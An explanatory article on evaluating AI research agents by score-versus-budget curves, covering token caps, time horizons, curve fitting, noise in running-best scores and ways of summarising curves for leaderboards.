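An agent's best score so far can rise because it keeps trying and eventually gets lucky. To check this, *EdgeBench* gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six scored 36.1, so Opus was also building on its earlier work.

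In Bespoke Labs' tests on 22 tasks, Opus 5 led Muse Spark 1.3 by 0.04 after 200 turns and by 0.14 at the end of the full run. Opus's average score rose from 0.441 to 0.592 between those points, while Muse Spark's rose from 0.403 to 0.449. Bespoke Labs also found that some of what an agent learns in a long run fits into one sentence. When Opus started again with a one-sentence hint drawn from earlier runs, it reached 0.547 in 200 turns, which is 70% of the gain from the full run.

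### The unit behind a single score

A single score also depends on a budget unit, which people often omit when they quote the score. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) covers a second benchmark called FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences. Five models worked on 25 machine-learning problems with access to H100 GPUs and a 12-hour limit, and Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average of 0.523. This ranking is at equal elapsed time and could be different at equal tokens or dollars.

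Two models with the same score may also have used very different amounts of each resource. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, which tests command-line work rather than research, lists these results:

| Model | Score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 5.8 billion | $4,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 3.6 billion | $6,500 |

Sol's and Fable's scores differ by less than their margins of error. Limiting both models to Fable's 3.6 billion tokens would have cut Sol's token use by 38%, while limiting both to Sol's $4,000 would have cut Fable's spending by 38%. The token limit could therefore put Fable ahead, and the dollar limit could put Sol ahead. The models ran in different harnesses, which may explain some of the difference in token use.

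Agents with similar scores can differ even more in the time they take. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked agents to choose the next step in 20 real biology lab projects. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. A ten-minute limit would have cut off most of Opus's runs and at most half of Astra's.

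### Raising the token cap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much agents' results depend on the token cap by raising it step by step on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. None of these is machine-learning research, so the results apply to research agents only by analogy.

In most of these areas, agents did better with more tokens. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's own cybersecurity set required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On a set of difficult mathematical and academic questions, results improved by about 22% with a cap of up to 5 million. On TerminalBench 2.0, one of the software benchmarks, scores were still rising at ten times the token count that public evaluations typically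 report.

The exception was HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. If that is right, research tasks with a quick validation score should behave more like software tasks. The rising curves in *AutoResearchExam* fit this explanation, but research with slow or noisy feedback could look more like HealthBench.

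Low caps affect long tasks most. For 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI compared how long a skilled human takes with the fewest tokens any agent needed. The relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens. A model that fails such a task at a lower cap may be able to solve it with more tokens.

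AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the power law predicts. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour task takes 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so if the 40-hour task takes a billion, the one-minute task takes about 400,000.

### How the cap changes the trend

AISI summarises a model's cybersecurity skill with an 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with a cap of 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in the cap raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

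The cap also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Among the best models released over the past year, the horizon's growth trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This can happen only if newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Suppose that the best model a year ago had a horizon of 15 minutes at the low cap and 30 minutes at the high cap:

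| Token cap | A year ago (invented) | Now | Doublings in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 3.0 | 4.0 months |
| 50 million | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 4.8 | 2.5 months |

The extra tokens doubled the old model's horizon but multiplied the new model's by seven. If they had multiplied both by seven, the two trends would be equally steep.

The low-cap horizons may be somewhat too short. AISI estimates them from "token-censored" success rates, presumably counting a success after more than 2.5 million tokens as a failure at that cap. But an agent that expects to have 50 million tokens has less reason to economize on the first 2.5 million. The averages also don't show that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

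Trends on research tasks could depend on the cap in the same way. *EdgeBench* reports that agents' learning speed on 18 of its tasks doubles about every three months, but it defines learning speed as the improvement in the first two hours. If newer models are better at using a long run, the improvement over twelve hours could be growing faster.

The cap also affects judgements about individual models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task and information from Anthropic. If Mythos gains more from extra budget than Fable does, the gap between them will look larger on a task with a higher cap.

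### Predicting the rest of a curve

AISI asks whether evaluators can predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs. *EdgeBench* suggests that they can, at least for averages over many tasks. Its average curves closely follow the formula

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid/*t*)^*β*)

Here *S*_max is the score at which the curve levels off, *t*_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and *β* sets how steep the rise is. *EdgeBench* derives this shape from a simple model in which the parts of a task the agent has already solved help it solve others, but fewer and fewer parts remain. If *x* is the share solved, progress per unit of log time is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which leads to the formula.

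A rough fit to Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 6 and 12 hours gives a *t*_mid of about 47 minutes, a *β* of 0.93 and a ceiling of about 55. With these values, the formula predicts a score of about 53 at 24 hours, so another 12 hours would add only about two points.

*EdgeBench* also fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average curve and predicted the rest, up to hour 12. The typical error was less than one point. This result is useful, but the test was easier than it sounds because the five models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. A forecast of no further progress would also have been fairly close.

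The data also can't show that this formula is the right one. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The formulas approach their ceilings at different rates, so two that predict similar scores at hour 12 may predict different scores on day three. The formula did fit curves of up to 72 hours, though only for two models on 18 tasks. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly, so an evaluator with only a few tasks should not rely on such a forecast.

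### Objections to curves

Measuring a curve can be expensive, especially when the experiments are large. OpenRSI, which builds research tasks from large open model-development projects, lists three sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. At $2.50 an hour, one run of the largest task costs about $52,000, and few evaluators could afford to repeat it at several caps for every agent.

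An evaluator who has completed a long run can score snapshots of it with little extra budget. One additional run at half the cap uses at most 50% more budget and shows whether the score is still rising.

Human curves cost more to collect. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research tasks for *RE-Bench*. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that is about $85,000 of expert time.

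Another objection is that the points on a curve are not independent. An agent keeps its high score for the rest of the run, so one lucky submission early on can put it ahead at twenty points in a row. Five runs with 24 hourly scores each therefore amount to five pieces of evidence rather than 120.

Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in an agent's average curve by resampling whole runs. With five runs, they draw five at random, allowing repeats, average the curves, and do this a thousand times. The spread of the thousand average curves shows the uncertainty at each budget. Recording where two agents' curves cross each time also gives a range for the crossing point. With many tasks, evaluators should resample the tasks too.

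Noise can also make a running best rise when the agent isn't improving. Suppose an agent submits the same solution repeatedly, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 10 measurements will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. This overestimate is larger for agents that submit more often, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.

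Bespoke Labs avoid plotting scores inflated by noise by picking the best submission on its validation score and plotting that submission's hidden test score. *TasteVal* does much the same, while METR re-ran the claimed improvements. Noise also inflates the best score at a single budget cap, so it is not a reason to prefer a single score to a curve.

Curves that cross don't give a single ranking, and no technical fix can change that, because the agents' order depends on the budget. Someone who knows their budget can read the ranking at that point. A leaderboard has to reduce each curve to one number, and there are several ways to do it.

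### Four ways to summarise a curve

| Summary | What the evaluator chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a stated cap | The unit and the cap | The order may differ at other caps |
| Budget to a stated score | The unit and the score | Some agents never reach the score |
| Crossing with a human curve | The unit and the cost or pace of human work | The curves may never cross, or cross at a shallow angle |
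| Area under the curve | The unit, the end point and the scale of the axis | The number has no direct practical meaning |

*TasteVal*'s compute multiplier is a version of the second summary, and METR's expenditure horizon is an example of the third. Bespoke Labs use the area under the curve to rank agents in *AutoResearchExam*. If an agent holds the score *rᵢ* for a time Δ*tᵢ*, and the whole run lasts *T*, the area is

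(Σ *rᵢ* Δ*tᵢ*) / *T*

The agent's average score over the run uses the whole curve and gives more weight to early progress. In a 24-hour run, an improvement at hour 2 counts for the remaining 22 hours, while one at hour 22 counts for only two.

The average also lags when one agent overtakes another. Fable had the higher hidden score from about hour three, but its average over the run did not pass Astra's until hour 22. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* describes Astra as leading until near the end of the 24 hours, which is true of the average but not of the hidden scores. If the benchmark had lasted 20 hours, Astra would have won, even though Fable had the higher score for about 17 of them.

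The end point and the scale of the axis can decide the winner. Take the invented agents A and B from the first section, and suppose that their scores change only at the hours listed there and are zero before the first hour. After 16 hours B leads by 70 to 52. These are their average scores under three rules:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 hours | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| Average over 32 hours, with no further progress | 47.7 | 56.6 |
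| Average from hour 1 to 16, with each doubling of time counting equally | 41.5 | 32.5 |

The first rule makes the agents almost equal, the second favours B and the third favours A. The area under a curve is therefore most useful when early results have value of their own, for example when a team starts using each improvement as soon as the agent finds it. The average over real time then measures how much the team benefits.

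For most other purposes, the score at a stated cap is easier to interpret, and a second score at a lower cap makes it much more informative. A reader who sees "58.8 with $200 and 52.4 with $50" knows the unit, the budget and that Opus 5.5 was still improving.
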